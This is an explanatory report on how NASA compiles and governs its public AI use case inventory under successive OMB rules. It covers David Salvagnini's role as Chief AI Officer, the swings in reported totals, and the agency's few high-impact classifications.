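# David Salvagnini and NASA's AI Use Case Inventory: How the Agency Lists and Governs Its AI

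## What was NASA required to do, and what was Salvagnini's part in it?

David Salvagnini was NASA's first Chief AI Officer (CAIO), from May 13, 2024 until the autumn of 2025. He was already the agency's chief data officer and held both posts during that time. His responsibilities included the AI use case inventory, a list of NASA's uses of AI. NASA must draw up the inventory at least once a year and submit it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets the rules for agencies' use of AI. It must also post a public version on its website.

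The inventory matters because NASA uses a great deal of AI and outsiders have few other ways to find out where. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that NASA and the Department of Commerce reported the most AI uses of any agencies for fiscal year 2022. The inventories also identify riskier uses. Government Executive (2026) reported that agencies across the government classed 445 uses in their 2025 inventories as "high-impact," meaning roughly that decisions affecting people's rights or safety are based on the AI's output. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of them. However, agencies fill in the inventories themselves, and GAO's review found incomplete entries.

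### The rules behind the inventory

A use case is one application of AI to one purpose. OMB's rules apply only to the function that relies on AI, so the software that helps the Perseverance rover choose a safe path on Mars can be a use case, but the rover as a whole is not.

At the end of his first term, President Trump required federal agencies to list their AI uses, through the White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020). Agencies had to inventory their current and planned uses, except classified and sensitive ones. They also had to share the inventories with the public and one another as far as practicable, according to govCDOiq's *Federal AI Use Case Repository*. Agencies began publishing annual inventories in June 2022, according to Digital Government Hub's *2024 Federal Agency Inventories of AI Use Cases*.

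Congress then wrote the inventory into law with the Advancing American AI Act of December 23, 2022. Under the relevant section of the U.S. Code, *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases*, OMB's director must require an inventory from each agency head within 60 days and continuously for five years after that. This made the requirement harder to undo, since a president can revoke an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal an act. The law also covers independent regulatory agencies, which the 2020 order had left out.

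The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on October 30 of that year, required each agency to designate a Chief AI Officer, a senior official accountable for its AI work. On March 28, 2024, OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10 that gave agencies 60 days to name their officer. It also required agencies, starting with the 2024 inventory, to mark which uses were "safety-impacting" or "rights-impacting," the two categories of riskier AI, and to report what risks those uses posed and how they were managing them.

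When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order, and on April 3 OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memorandum directs agencies to clear away "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and adopt AI faster, but it kept the yearly inventory and the Chief AI Officer. It merged the two risk categories into one, high-impact AI, and encouraged agencies to update their public lists as their uses change, without waiting for the annual round. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* cites the 2022 act and the 2020 order alongside M-25-21, so the duty to publish a list now rests on three documents, two of which predate the post of Chief AI Officer.

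The exemptions barely changed from one memorandum to the next. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to compile itemized inventories. Neither memorandum covers AI that is part of a national security system, such as a classified military network. Both also exclude AI that an agency uses for basic or applied research, unless the research aims to develop a particular AI application for the agency. Because much of NASA's AI serves scientific research, this last exclusion matters more there than at a benefits office, and it leaves room for judgment about what belongs on the list.

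The government's term for AI has also changed. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which introduces the term "super intelligence." The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory* restates the old duty using the new term. In *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, Dinner (2026) uses internal documents and meeting recordings to describe how the order is reshaping NASA's communications and digital systems. These changes came about a year after Salvagnini left, and his own statements use the older term throughout.

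### What a Chief AI Officer does

M-24-10 gave the officer 21 duties in three areas: coordinating the agency's use of AI, promoting innovation, and managing risk. The coordinating duties included advising the head of the agency, tracking AI activity through the inventory, and writing a compliance plan and an AI strategy. To promote innovation, the officer had to find and remove barriers to responsible use, and make the case to colleagues and the public for AI's benefits. To manage risk, the officer had to assess individual applications and set up controls to keep the agency from using AI that broke the rules, and could waive specific safeguards for a particular use.

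One person therefore had to advocate for AI and decide when the agency should stop using it. OMB kept both duties in 2025 but shortened the list to ten headings. It removed the duty to promote equity and inclusion in AI governance and kept the duty to maintain the inventory. New entries included a process for independent review of high-impact uses before anyone accepts their risks, and help with tracking the agency's AI spending.

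Both memorandums also require the officer at a large agency such as NASA to hold a post at the level of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the career civil service, or an equivalent. The officer must be senior enough to deal regularly with the agency's second-in-command.

### Salvagnini's route to the post

Salvagnini came from the parts of government that do not have to publish itemized inventories. According to his official NASA biography, *David Salvagnini*, he spent 21 years in the Air Force, retired in May 2005 as a communications and computer systems officer, and joined the Defense Intelligence Agency as a civilian the same month. His posts there included chief data officer and technical director in the chief information office, and he supported the introduction of AI tools and methods for using them in intelligence analysis. He later became chief architect in the office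 of the intelligence community's chief information officer, where he worked to get the agencies' systems to share data. He moved to NASA in June 2023 as chief data officer.

Biden's order came out four months later, and NASA asked Salvagnini to lead a "tiger team," a temporary group of specialists, to work out how the agency should respond. The team took its recommendations to the administrator and deputy administrator. On May 13, 2024, Administrator Bill Nelson named Salvagnini Chief AI Officer, effective immediately, two weeks before OMB's deadline. Until then, NASA's chief scientist, Kate Calvin, had been its acting responsible AI official.

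Salvagnini remained chief data officer when he took on the AI role, and Nelson did not create a separate office for it. The tiger team had considered whether data and AI should have one executive or two. In a 2024 Federal News Network interview, *Meet something new for NASA*, Salvagnini favored one because AI depends on data, which someone has to manage throughout its life so that it is fit for AI to use. He also said that the committees and rules governing data overlap with those governing AI, and he thought the two might eventually converge.

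OMB's rules permitted the arrangement, and MeriTalk's *NASA Names CDO David Salvagnini First AI Chief* noted that most agencies had also given the job to an existing official. But M-24-10 required that, at large agencies, a primary role of the officer be AI specifically, "as opposed to data or IT issues in general." An executive with two portfolios might struggle to meet that standard, and Salvagnini's answer was to delegate. He had a deputy for AI and had just selected another for data, and he compared his position to that of a chief information officer who oversees a broad range of work. His team had also advised NASA to reconsider the combined role after six months and then every year. M-25-21 dropped the sentence about a primary role, and with it the main textual objection to a joint post.

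He was more exact later, in *Inside NASA's Data Command Center* (Bordoloi, 2025), where he said that NASA kept data governance and AI governance distinct but put one executive in charge of both. Data governance deals with how the agency takes in and manages data, while AI governance examines proposed projects, their risks, and whether the use is responsible. He added that preparing the data is often harder than the AI part of a project, and cited a saying he likes, "AI needs data more than data needs AI." That is a good argument for close cooperation between the two offices, but a weaker one for giving both to the same person, since two officials could also cooperate. He did not offer evidence that the joint post had worked better than separate ones would have.

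### Compliance and usefulness

Salvagnini compared his job to a conductor's from the start. "If NASA were a symphony, I'm the conductor," he told staff at a town hall in May 2024, as quoted in Payload's *NASA Stresses Responsible Use of AI In Town Hall*. He repeated the comparison in an interview that year, Aerospace America's *David Salvagnini, NASA's chief AI officer*, explaining that he does not play the instruments and is not the expert in any section of the orchestra. In this comparison, the experts stay in the missions and research centers, and headquarters coordinates their work.

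In the same interview, Salvagnini gave his fullest account of how to make such an office work. When he first discussed the role with NASA's leaders, he distinguished what the Biden administration was asking for from what was in NASA's own interest, and he pitched the job as covering both. He reasoned that people in an organization rally around an office that helps them adopt AI and shows them how to use it responsibly, rather than an instruction to comply, and that the resulting partnerships give the office its momentum.

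Generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request, made this argument much stronger. NASA already had demanding checks for older forms of AI. Engineers test anything that goes into a spacecraft or an aircraft system, and scientists subject results to peer review and replication. But employees can use a chatbot without any comparable check. Salvagnini concluded that the main task was to train the workforce, and in the summer of 2024 NASA ran a "Summer of AI" campaign with material for both beginners and specialists with doctorates. He repeatedly said that employees remain accountable for their work, whatever tool they use.

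Salvagnini told Federal News Network that the longer NASA went without AI tools inside its own protected network, the greater the risk to its data, because people would find their own ways of using outside ones. Giving staff useful tools was therefore also a safety measure. He applied the same idea to governance. Headquarters would set common conditions, and each mission organization would build oversight to fit its own work. He said that imposing a single solution from above was no way to win friends at NASA.

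The inventory depends on this kind of goodwill more than its legal basis would suggest. OMB can order NASA to produce a list, but headquarters cannot see every model a research group trains, so it relies on people across the agency to report what they are doing. Salvagnini seems to have understood this. When Aerospace America asked him, in his first months in the job, what he wanted to have accomplished within a year, he began with the inventory, then spoke of wider awareness of AI use across NASA and a distributed network of people to sustain it. The interviews do not show whether staff reported more fully because they found his office helpful.

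### Departure

Salvagnini left through deferred resignation, a program under which federal employees agreed to resign and stayed on the payroll until a later date. The trade outlet FedScoop reported that his transition out of NASA began on October 31, 2025, and that Kevin Murphy took over in an acting capacity on November 30. Bordoloi's interview, dated November 18, still gave Salvagnini both titles.

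Murphy is the chief science data officer of NASA's Science Mission Directorate, and he kept that job when he took on the other two. In a podcast that NASA (2026) released in May, he described himself as acting, and in late August his official biography, NASA's *Kevin Murphy*, still listed him as acting. As of early December 2026, NASA does not appear to have named a permanent successor.

*Treating Data and Software as Strategic Assets and Accelerating AI* (Cowing, 2026) contains a September note to staff from Deputy Administrator Matt Anderson, who announced that the Chief Data and AI Officer is now NASA's "enterprise authority" for governing both data and AI. A single Data and AI Governance Board will make the agency-level decisions, with Anderson as chair and the officer as vice-chair. Salvagnini had thought this convergence possible in 2024, but it happened after he had left. Anderson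 does not name the current officer in the note.

NASA published its 2025 inventory after Salvagnini left, and its public page for the list, *AI Inventory*, names Murphy as the responsible officer. The 2024 inventory is the one NASA both compiled and released while Salvagnini was Chief AI Officer.

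## Why did NASA's published list fall from hundreds of uses to 18 and rise again to 425?

NASA reported 390 uses of AI for fiscal year 2022, 18 in its 2024 inventory, and 425 for 2025. Most of these changes came from decisions about what to count, especially whether to include planned projects and research. NASA officials gave similar explanations for the first sharp fall, in 2022, and for the rise in 2025.

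### The first inventory

NASA sent its first inventory to OMB in March 2022, after two years of work. The NASA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, examined it in *NASA's Management of Its Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2023). NASA usually manages AI as part of a larger project, such as a spacecraft or a software system, so it had no separate record of its AI. Staff had to request information from AI users across the agency and then check the replies by hand. Officials told the auditors they had avoided creating a special process for AI because they wanted to limit bureaucracy and promote innovation.

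The auditors found three definitions of AI at NASA: one in an ethics framework from April 2021, one in a plan from September 2022, and one on an internal website. The differences were small but could change what people reported. For example, only the 2022 plan mentioned robots. One definition referred to "computerized capabilities" and another to "computer systems," which might lead a team to list both a computer and the AI program running on it. Staff told the auditors they used their own understanding of AI. One official would have reported any case of a computer "being taught to do something without specifying the task," while another suggested leaving the decision to project managers.

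The public version that NASA finished in October 2022 had 84 percent fewer entries than its March submission. Officials said they had removed planned and proposed projects. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recorded 390 uses in NASA's submission for fiscal year 2022, of which NASA had marked 375 as fit for release. Fu (2023), a student research poster that tallied agencies' inventories, counted 60 for NASA. Cutting 375 by 84 percent leaves exactly 60, so GAO's figure probably comes from the March version and Fu's from the October one. If so, most of the fall from hundreds to 18 took place in 2022, before Salvagnini joined NASA.

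NASA's 390 entries, the most of any agency, made up nearly a third of the 1,241 that GAO found across the government, but some should not have been there. GAO reported that NASA had left out required information and listed some uses more than once. NASA had also included research and development, which agencies were supposed to exclude. Nine agencies, including NASA, wrongly listed a total of 277 research entries.

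The inspector general recommended that NASA adopt a single definition of AI, use it for the inventory, find a way to classify AI for cybersecurity, and track its AI spending. NASA agreed in full or in part, and the inspector general has since closed the recommendation on a single definition. NASA accepted the first of GAO's two recommendations, to update its plan for bringing each AI application into line with the 2020 executive order or retiring it. It only partly accepted the second, to complete the inventory and make it follow the instructions. In a letter in May 2024, the month Salvagnini was appointed, NASA told GAO that it expected to finish both by December. GAO still lists both as open, but its latest entry on NASA describes that letter, so the status is weak evidence of what NASA did afterwards. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) lists program costs, cybersecurity and contracting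 as the priority areas for NASA, but not the inventory.

### What Salvagnini expected

Early in the job, Salvagnini said NASA had reported more AI uses than any other agency for "the last couple years," according to Payload's *Prompting NASA's New AI Chief, David Salvagnini*, published in June 2024. He told Federal News Network that NASA had reported "over 400" in the past. These remarks roughly match what NASA sent to OMB in 2022, which GAO totaled at 390, but not the shorter public list. In Fu's tally, NASA had 60 uses, fewer than the Energy Department, with at least 117, and the Interior Department, with 65.

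He also predicted to Federal News Network that the inventory would grow in some respects, but that because of rule changes it "may actually shrink a little bit." In his Aerospace America interview, he said that OMB had made it much clearer what was "in and out of bounds." He seems to have made the prediction before OMB issued its final instructions for the year, on August 14. The drop that followed was far larger than he had suggested. The new list had 95 percent fewer entries than the 390 of 2022 and 70 percent fewer than the 60 that Fu counted.

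### The 18 uses of 2024

OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) excluded research and development from agencies' inventories. It used the definition in the government's budget rules, which covers systematic work to increase knowledge and "to devise new applications using available knowledge." Agencies still had to list research AI if it was already controlling or significantly influencing decisions about individuals, or if they had approved an agreement to move it into operation. Planned uses counted only once an agency had committed resources or approved a formal plan.

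Under these rules, a NASA laboratory could spend years developing a navigation model for a future rover, and the model could stay off the list until someone approved handing it over to a mission.

OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, which combines the agencies' lists, has 2,133 entries, 18 of them from NASA. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates mortgage finance companies, also has 18.

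In an article about the list, NASA described the entries as active uses and named 17. Several are for planetary exploration. AEGIS collects scientific data autonomously, and SPOC classifies soil and other surface features, mainly on Mars. ASPEN and CLASP help plan and schedule missions. Other tools monitor volcanoes, floods and wildfires on Earth. Two projects involve air traffic control, one of which analyzes letters of agreement. The office tools include a service that tags scientific information by topic and a system for managing purchase cards.

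Some of these entries overlap. The article lists the Perseverance rover as one use and its path-finding software, terrain-based navigation and onboard planner as separate uses, although a whole rover is not a use case under OMB's rules. It also lists SensorWeb, an environmental monitoring system, alongside a version of SensorWeb for volcanoes.

NASA may also have left out AI that it had bought or that contractors had built for it. OMB wanted agencies to list such AI, but NASA's website described the 2024 inventory as showing projects that used AI tools developed in-house. Staff may have applied that description literally, or it may have been old wording that nobody updated, since NASA had used the same phrase in its 2023 report.

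### The AI registry

While preparing the 2024 list, NASA was also planning a permanent record to replace the data call. In its compliance plan of September 23, 2024, NASA (2024) promised an internal AI registry that staff could update at any time. NASA would load every use from its earlier inventories into the registry and require the contact person for each one to update the entry. Staff would archive entries for expired uses instead of deleting them, and could name a new contact person if the contact had changed.

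The registry would also hold uses that NASA did not have to report to OMB. Each year, staff would check whether any of them had become reportable because the AI had matured, it had begun to affect safety or rights, or OMB had changed its rules. NASA would then compile the federal inventory from the registry, and its AI Strategy Board would approve the submission.

This design addresses the inspector general's main practical complaint, that compiling the list by hand was slow and prone to error. It would also let the published total rise sharply without any new projects. NASA could hold several hundred research projects in the registry, publish 18 entries under one year's rules, and publish most of the rest when the rules changed. The later figures are consistent with this explanation, but outsiders cannot check it because the registry is internal.

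### The rise to 425

In its instructions for 2025, OMB narrowed the research exemption to match the two memorandums. Agencies now had to list research meant to produce a particular AI application for their own use. The two exceptions from 2024 remained. OMB also told agencies to list uses in "pre-deployment," which it defined as the development or acquisition stage. The laboratory's unfinished navigation model, which NASA could omit in 2024, now belonged on the list.

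NASA reported 425 uses for 2025. According to Government Executive, only the Department of Health and Human Services reported more, with 447. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren said the increase did not come from a major change in the agency's strategy or actual use. She attributed it to new reporting requirements and feedback on the 2024 submissions, and said the list now included research and development that NASA had not reported before. That is true compared with 2024, but GAO had found research entries in the 2022 submission.

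The Energy Department's record supports Dooren's explanation. The department also does a great deal of research, and its list grew in 2023, when it cited a clarification of what counted as research and development. Its total fell the next year, then rose from 79 to 340 in 2025. But Dooren did not say how many of NASA's 407 additional entries were research, so some could be new uses.

The total has changed slightly since. *AI for NASA Science*, an undated slide presentation by Murphy, gives the current number as 427 and calls the list a "dynamic inventory." FedScoop's *From space photography to mission readiness, NASA turns to AI to alleviate* reports that NASA updated the list again on May 14, 2026, and puts the total at more than 400. NASA's inventory page now says the agency has submitted an updated list "for 2026" but gives no total. It describes the contents as projects that use AI for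 research and to create tools and models for public benefit, and says that many are still in formulation or development. Agencies had until January 28, 2026 to publish their 2025 inventories, so the list "for 2026" may be the 2025 inventory under a different year.

### Comparing the totals

| Inventory | NASA uses | What NASA counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2022, as sent to OMB | 390 | Current and planned uses, with some research and duplicates | GAO |
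| Public list, probably October 2022 | 60 | The same list without planned or proposed projects | Fu |
| 2024 | 18 | Active uses, with most research excluded | OMB |
| 2025 | 425 | Uses at every stage, including research to build tools for NASA | FedScoop |

NASA's published list grew almost 24-fold between 2024 and 2025, from 18 uses to 425. If actual use barely changed, as Dooren said, the 2024 list included only about 4 percent of the uses it would have had under the 2025 rules.

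A fairer comparison would cover only AI in regular operation. NASA described the 2024 entries as active, while FedScoop found that the "overwhelming majority" of entries on the May 2026 list were in pre-deployment or pilot stages. FedScoop did not give an exact share, but if it were 90 percent, about 42 of the 425 would be in operation, or 2.4 times the 18 listed in 2024. Even that could overstate the growth if NASA left some purchased products off the 2024 list.

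NASA's change also inflates the figures for the whole government. The combined inventory grew nearly 70 percent, from 2,133 uses to about 3,600. Without NASA, it would have grown roughly 50 percent, from 2,115 to about 3,175. When FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, whether the increase came from better reporting or from new uses, she replied, "It's probably both and also NASA." NASA's new entries made science the most common category of AI use across the government.

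The totals are also a poor guide to how heavily people use AI. Under the 2025 rules, an agency can collectively report 20 common uses of commercial AI, such as drafting documents, writing code and summarizing long reports. Thousands of NASA employees could start using a chatbot for these tasks without adding an individual entry.

More specialized tools can be hard to find on the list as well. In November 2025, staff at the Johnson Space Center built an AI agent called Holy Grail. It gathered data from ten areas to help officials judge whether Artemis II, the crewed mission around the Moon, was ready to fly. Holy Grail runs on Luna, an internal platform where NASA's AI tools used about 19 billion tokens in six weeks. Tokens are the small units of text that language models process. FedScoop searched the May 2026 inventory and found neither name. NASA may have listed them under other names,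 but each would probably still count as one use, like the purchase card system.

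## Which NASA uses of AI count as a risk to safety or rights?

NASA classes one of the 425 AI uses on its 2025 list as high-impact, a label that requires extra safeguards. In 2024, Salvagnini had described broad areas of NASA's work, including the movement of vehicles of every kind, as subject to the safety rules. Some of the difference is because OMB reworded the test in 2025 and because a large share of NASA's AI is still in development. NASA has published too little about its decisions to show how much each reason matters.

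### The two categories of 2024

Under M-24-10, OMB called an AI use "safety-impacting" if its output "produces an action or serves as a principal basis for a decision" that could significantly affect safety. The definition covered human life and health, the environment, critical infrastructure, and "strategic assets or resources," including high-value property. AI that could damage only an expensive spacecraft could therefore still be safety-impacting.

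A use was "rights-impacting" if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or organization. The decision or action also had to have a legal or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, liberties or privacy, their equal access to opportunities such as housing and employment, or their access to critical government services.

OMB also listed purposes that it presumed to be risky. The presumption applied if an agency used or expected to use AI to "control or significantly influence" one of the listed activities in real-world conditions. Several entries on the safety list describe ordinary work at NASA, such as testing equipment whose failure would be dangerous, controlling the safety-critical functions of traffic control systems, and moving vehicles autonomously or semi-autonomously on land, underground, at sea, in the air or in space. The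 rights list included hiring, pay, promotion and performance management. Medical diagnosis was on both lists.

Only an agency's Chief AI Officer could decide that a listed use did not meet the definition. The officer had to base the decision on a written risk assessment of the particular system and its context, and report it to OMB within 30 days.

### Salvagnini's examples

Salvagnini explained the categories to Federal News Network soon after his appointment. His first safety example was vehicles that move "across ground, sea, air or space." NASA moves vehicles through space, he said, so any AI that helps it do so is subject to the safety criteria. He said air traffic control, where people were starting to experiment with AI to increase capacity, would "certainly" be a safety case too.

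His description of vehicles is slightly broader than OMB's. Software that schedules a spacecraft's observations helps the mission but does not necessarily steer anything, so it might need an assessment under his description without meeting OMB's presumption. A broader description makes sense for a first screening because specialists can examine only the uses that someone raises, and they can clear a use after examining it.

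He expected NASA to have far fewer rights cases than other departments. NASA does not decide health claims, education benefits or housing requests, and it handles little data about the public. The likely exceptions were in human resources, where NASA might use AI to sort job candidates or, later, to evaluate employees' performance. He said NASA was not doing either at the time but was considering it.

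He also gave hiring as an example of a rights case in an interview with Aerospace America, again adding that he was not saying NASA used AI this way. He was wary of hiring tools sold by small startups that rush to market, and asked whether they would test them rigorously enough for NASA to trust their assurances that the tools were free of bias. He expected many vendors to add AI to their existing products through updates, so NASA could end up with a rights-impacting use without anyone there deciding to automate hiring.

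Salvagnini told Aerospace America that he saw an exciting opportunity in using AI to help astronauts diagnose a medical emergency in space from a curated library of conditions. If AI provided the diagnosis, OMB would have presumed that the use affected both safety and rights. Neither interview mentions medicine as a risk category.

### How NASA identifies a risky use

Under NASA's September 2024 compliance plan, leaders in each organization and the experts who use the AI make the initial decision about whether something is AI and, if so, whether it meets the definition of a risk to safety or to rights. They use the federal definitions and NASA's policies and standards. The Chief AI Officer's team and the AI Strategic Working Group, a staff body that advises NASA's senior AI board, provide examples.

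The officer's team and the governance bodies then track and check these judgments and help settle unclear cases. NASA also planned workshops where the owners of AI uses could work through the categories with specialists from its Office of Safety and Mission Assurance. The senior board reviews the assessments.

This arrangement leaves the decision to the people who know each system best. A navigation engineer knows better than headquarters what happens when a model fails, but also has a reason to prefer the lower-risk label, because the higher-risk one brings more work. The central check can correct for this only if headquarters examines the uses that experts have judged harmless as well as the ones they flag. NASA did not specify in the plan how thorough the check would be.

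In its article about the 18 uses on the 2024 list, NASA described what the tools do but did not say which ones it had classed as safety- or rights-impacting. Under OMB's presumptions, the system that steers the Perseverance rover would count as safety-impacting, and a tool for optimizing air traffic control probably would too. The case is weaker for the tool that analyzes air traffic letters of agreement, since it does not direct aircraft. According to FedScoop, about 16 percent of uses across the government had one of the labels in 2024, a rate that would give NASA about three.

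### The single test of 2025

In M-25-21, OMB defined high-impact AI as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect." The effect can be on civil rights or privacy, access to employment and other programs, access to critical government services, human health and safety, critical infrastructure or public safety, or strategic assets. OMB no longer lists the environment separately.

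OMB had already used the phrase "principal basis" in both 2024 definitions. The important changes were to the wording around it and to the procedure for clearing a use.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AI that acts directly | Covered if its output "produces an action" that could affect safety | Covered if its output is a principal basis for the action |
| When OMB presumes a use is risky | AI would "control or significantly influence" a listed activity | AI is a principal basis for a decision or action on the list |
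| Vehicles on the list | Land, underground, sea, air and space | Land, sea, air and underground, if they could seriously injure people |
| Hiring and performance management | On the list | On the list |
| Who can clear a listed use | Only the Chief AI Officer, after a written risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official," who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing |
| When OMB hears about it | Within 30 days | On request |

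The most important change is to the presumption of risk. In 2024, OMB presumed a tool was risky if it significantly influenced a listed decision, and the Chief AI Officer had to show otherwise. In 2025, the presumption applies only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision, which is also the main condition in the definition. The list is therefore much less useful for identifying uses that an agency might overlook.

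OMB does not define "principal basis" in the memorandum, but it tells agencies to consider the AI's specific output and its potential risks. In a footnote, OMB adds that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself, if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. Under the memorandum, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The test still appears to be in force, since NASA lists M-25-21 on its public AI page next to the 2026 executive order on "super intelligence."

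### Rover navigation and job applicants

Applying both tests to the same examples shows what the new wording changes. The answers here come from OMB's text and are not NASA rulings.

Perseverance's AutoNav software chooses a safe path as the rover drives. *AI for Science* (Mercer, 2026), a slide presentation by the chief technologist of NASA's Science Mission Directorate, shows AutoNav diverting the rover around hazards in April 2023. AutoNav falls under the 2024 rules' presumption for vehicles. It also fits the definition, which did not require a risk to people, because its output produces an action and the rover is high-value property.

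Under the 2025 rules, the presumption no longer applies to AutoNav, because it can't injure anyone on Mars. AutoNav still seems to fit the definition, since its output is the principal basis for how the rover steers and high-value property still counts as a strategic asset. However, NASA could argue that other safeguards make serious damage unlikely. Mercer's slides show one such safeguard, a "guarded drive" that stopped the rover before it reached a rock in June 2021.

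A harder case came in December 2025, when, according to Mercer, a generative AI model planned one of the rover's routes. Suppose human drivers approved such a route before sending it to Mars. If they had planned their own route and compared the two, the AI's plan might be only one input, but if they had only checked it for obvious errors, it would be hard to deny that the plan was a principal basis for the drive.

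The same problem arises in hiring. If a tool ranks 500 applicants and a manager interviews the top 20 without reading the other applications, the ranking is the reason 480 people are rejected. The tool is therefore rights-impacting under the 2024 rules and high-impact under the 2025 rules. Both sets of rules list "preemployment screening."

The manager might instead read all 500 applications and use the ranking as a second opinion. Under the 2024 rules, OMB would still have presumed the tool to be rights-impacting if it significantly influenced the outcome. Salvagnini could have cleared it, but only personally and in writing. Under the 2025 rules, NASA could decide that the manager's own reading was the principal basis for the decision, so the presumption would not apply. The applicants would have little way of knowing how much the ranking had affected them.

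### NASA's one high-impact use

Dooren, the NASA spokeswoman, told FedScoop in April 2026 that the agency had at first identified three uses as potentially high-impact, "but after thorough assessment they did not meet the criteria." FedScoop reported that NASA had one high-impact use by then. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's file, also lists one.

Neither source names the one NASA use listed as a risk to safety or rights. Unless NASA reversed its decision on the three uses it had cleared, this is a fourth. It could be among the 15 uses whose details NASA withheld, out of 24 withheld across the government.

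NASA's one high-impact use in 425 is about 0.2 percent, compared with 12 percent across the government. Much of the government's share comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose work is very different from NASA's. The Energy Department is a closer comparison because it also has large research programs. According to AI Analytics, it classed 29 of its 340 uses, or about 9 percent, as high-impact. The Energy Department's other work may explain some of the gap between it and NASA, but doing a lot of research does not by itself bring the share close to zero.

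Dooren said NASA's number is low because strict safety standards for human spaceflight keep most of its AI systems "in the research or discovery phases." This is plausible given the large share of early-stage projects on NASA's list. But an early-stage project can still qualify as high-impact. OMB describes high-impact AI as AI that could have significant impacts "when deployed," and its presumptions cover expected uses as well as current ones.

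Agencies have little reason to decide early whether an AI use is high-impact, because the inventory's questions depend on how mature a project is, and OMB requires detailed risk answers only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. NASA's count of high-impact uses could therefore rise as its projects go into operation, even if the projects become no riskier.

The explanation also works less well for tools already in use. NASA described AutoNav as active in 2024, and it reports on its current AI page that it uses AI to streamline commercial flight routes. That software, the Digital Information Platform, is meant to develop safe, fuel-efficient routes autonomously and to support flight controllers. Salvagnini had given both tools' areas, vehicles and air traffic, as safety examples. NASA lists only one high-impact use, so it cannot have given both tools that label.

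Dooren added that every NASA use of AI had undergone an impact assessment. OMB requires one only for high-impact AI. If these were full assessments, NASA did far more than it had to, but Dooren may have meant a shorter screening.

### The dispute over "principal basis"

Agencies across the government listed 110 uses as presumed high-impact but not actually high-impact. Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow, told FedScoop that many agencies had justified this by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She called the definition "extremely narrow."

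Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, thought the phrase "principal basis" could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. AI often informs a decision that a person makes, and it "can be really hard to tell" whether the AI was the principal basis for it. She said it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

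NASA's Holy Grail, the AI agent that gathered data on whether Artemis II was ready to fly, is an example of what she means. In FedScoop's *From space photography to mission readiness, NASA turns to AI*, Troy LeBlanc, chief information officer of the Johnson Space Center, said the tool helps prepare risk-based recommendations but "doesn't actually answer a go or no-go question." By his account, officials made the decision, but four astronauts' lives depended on it, and a summary that left out a warning sign could have misled them. An outsider cannot tell from a description of the software how much of the underlying data the officials also read, and therefore how much they relied on the summary.

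OMB argues for a narrower test in M-25-21 because it wants safeguards to match the expected risk of a use. It also says policies should contain "the minimum number of requirements necessary" for trustworthy AI. Friedler's question would cover many minor uses. For example, if an engineer preparing a safety review found an old report through NASA's document-tagging service, that service would be part of the decision-making process. Requiring the same safeguards for it as for software that flies an aircraft would leave staff less time to work on the aircraft software.

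This is a good argument against applying every safeguard to every tool that informs an important decision, but a weaker one against making agencies explain why such a tool is not high-impact. OMB acknowledges later in the same memorandum that risks can arise even when AI "merely informs" a decision. The 2024 presumption was a reasonable compromise. Its phrase "significantly influence" would leave out the document-tagging service but could cover a summary that shapes a launch decision, and an agency could still clear the use after assessing it.

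The available figures do not show that the new wording let many uses avoid the riskier categories. The share of uses in those categories fell from about 16 percent in 2024 to 12 percent in 2025, but the number rose from roughly 340 to 445. NASA accounts for some of the drop in share because it added hundreds of entries but only one high-impact use. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14 percent.

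NASA does not explain on its inventory page why it cleared the three uses, which makes these decisions harder to judge. M-25-21 requires agencies to release a summary of each determination and its justification, where the law allows, but OMB's 2025 reporting instructions set a deadline only for summaries of waivers.

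## Who oversees AI at NASA, and what happens to a risky use?

Under the system NASA set up while Salvagnini was Chief AI Officer, the Deputy Administrator makes the top-level decisions about AI. A board of senior officials advises, and a staff working group does the preparatory work. The missions and research centers oversee their own projects from day to day. A risky use must meet safeguards or receive a waiver. NASA planned to order people to stop using an AI system only as a last resort. NASA documented this process in 2024, under rules that OMB has since replaced, and does not appear to have published a newer version.

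### The board and the working group

The upper tier is the AI Strategy Board. Its charter (NASA, 2025), which took effect on January 28, 2025, makes the Deputy Administrator the chair and sole decision-maker. The Chief AI Officer is the alternate chair and decides when the deputy is absent. The other members advise. They come from the mission directorates, which run NASA's programs; from support offices such as finance, legal, procurement and human resources; and from the safety, engineering and medical offices, which NASA calls its technical authorities.

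The board meets quarterly or as needed. It approves NASA's AI strategy and the yearly submission to OMB, and it reviews AI policies, assessments of risky uses and the procedures for waivers. Appeals go to the Mission Support Council, to which the board reports, though NASA expected appeals to be rare.

Under NASA's September 2024 compliance plan, the board was to build agency-wide consensus on AI policies, but under the charter, it only reviews them. Having a single decision-maker prevents deadlock and makes clear who is accountable. It also lets the deputy overrule the heads of safety and engineering at the board, and their main recourse would then be an appeal to the council.

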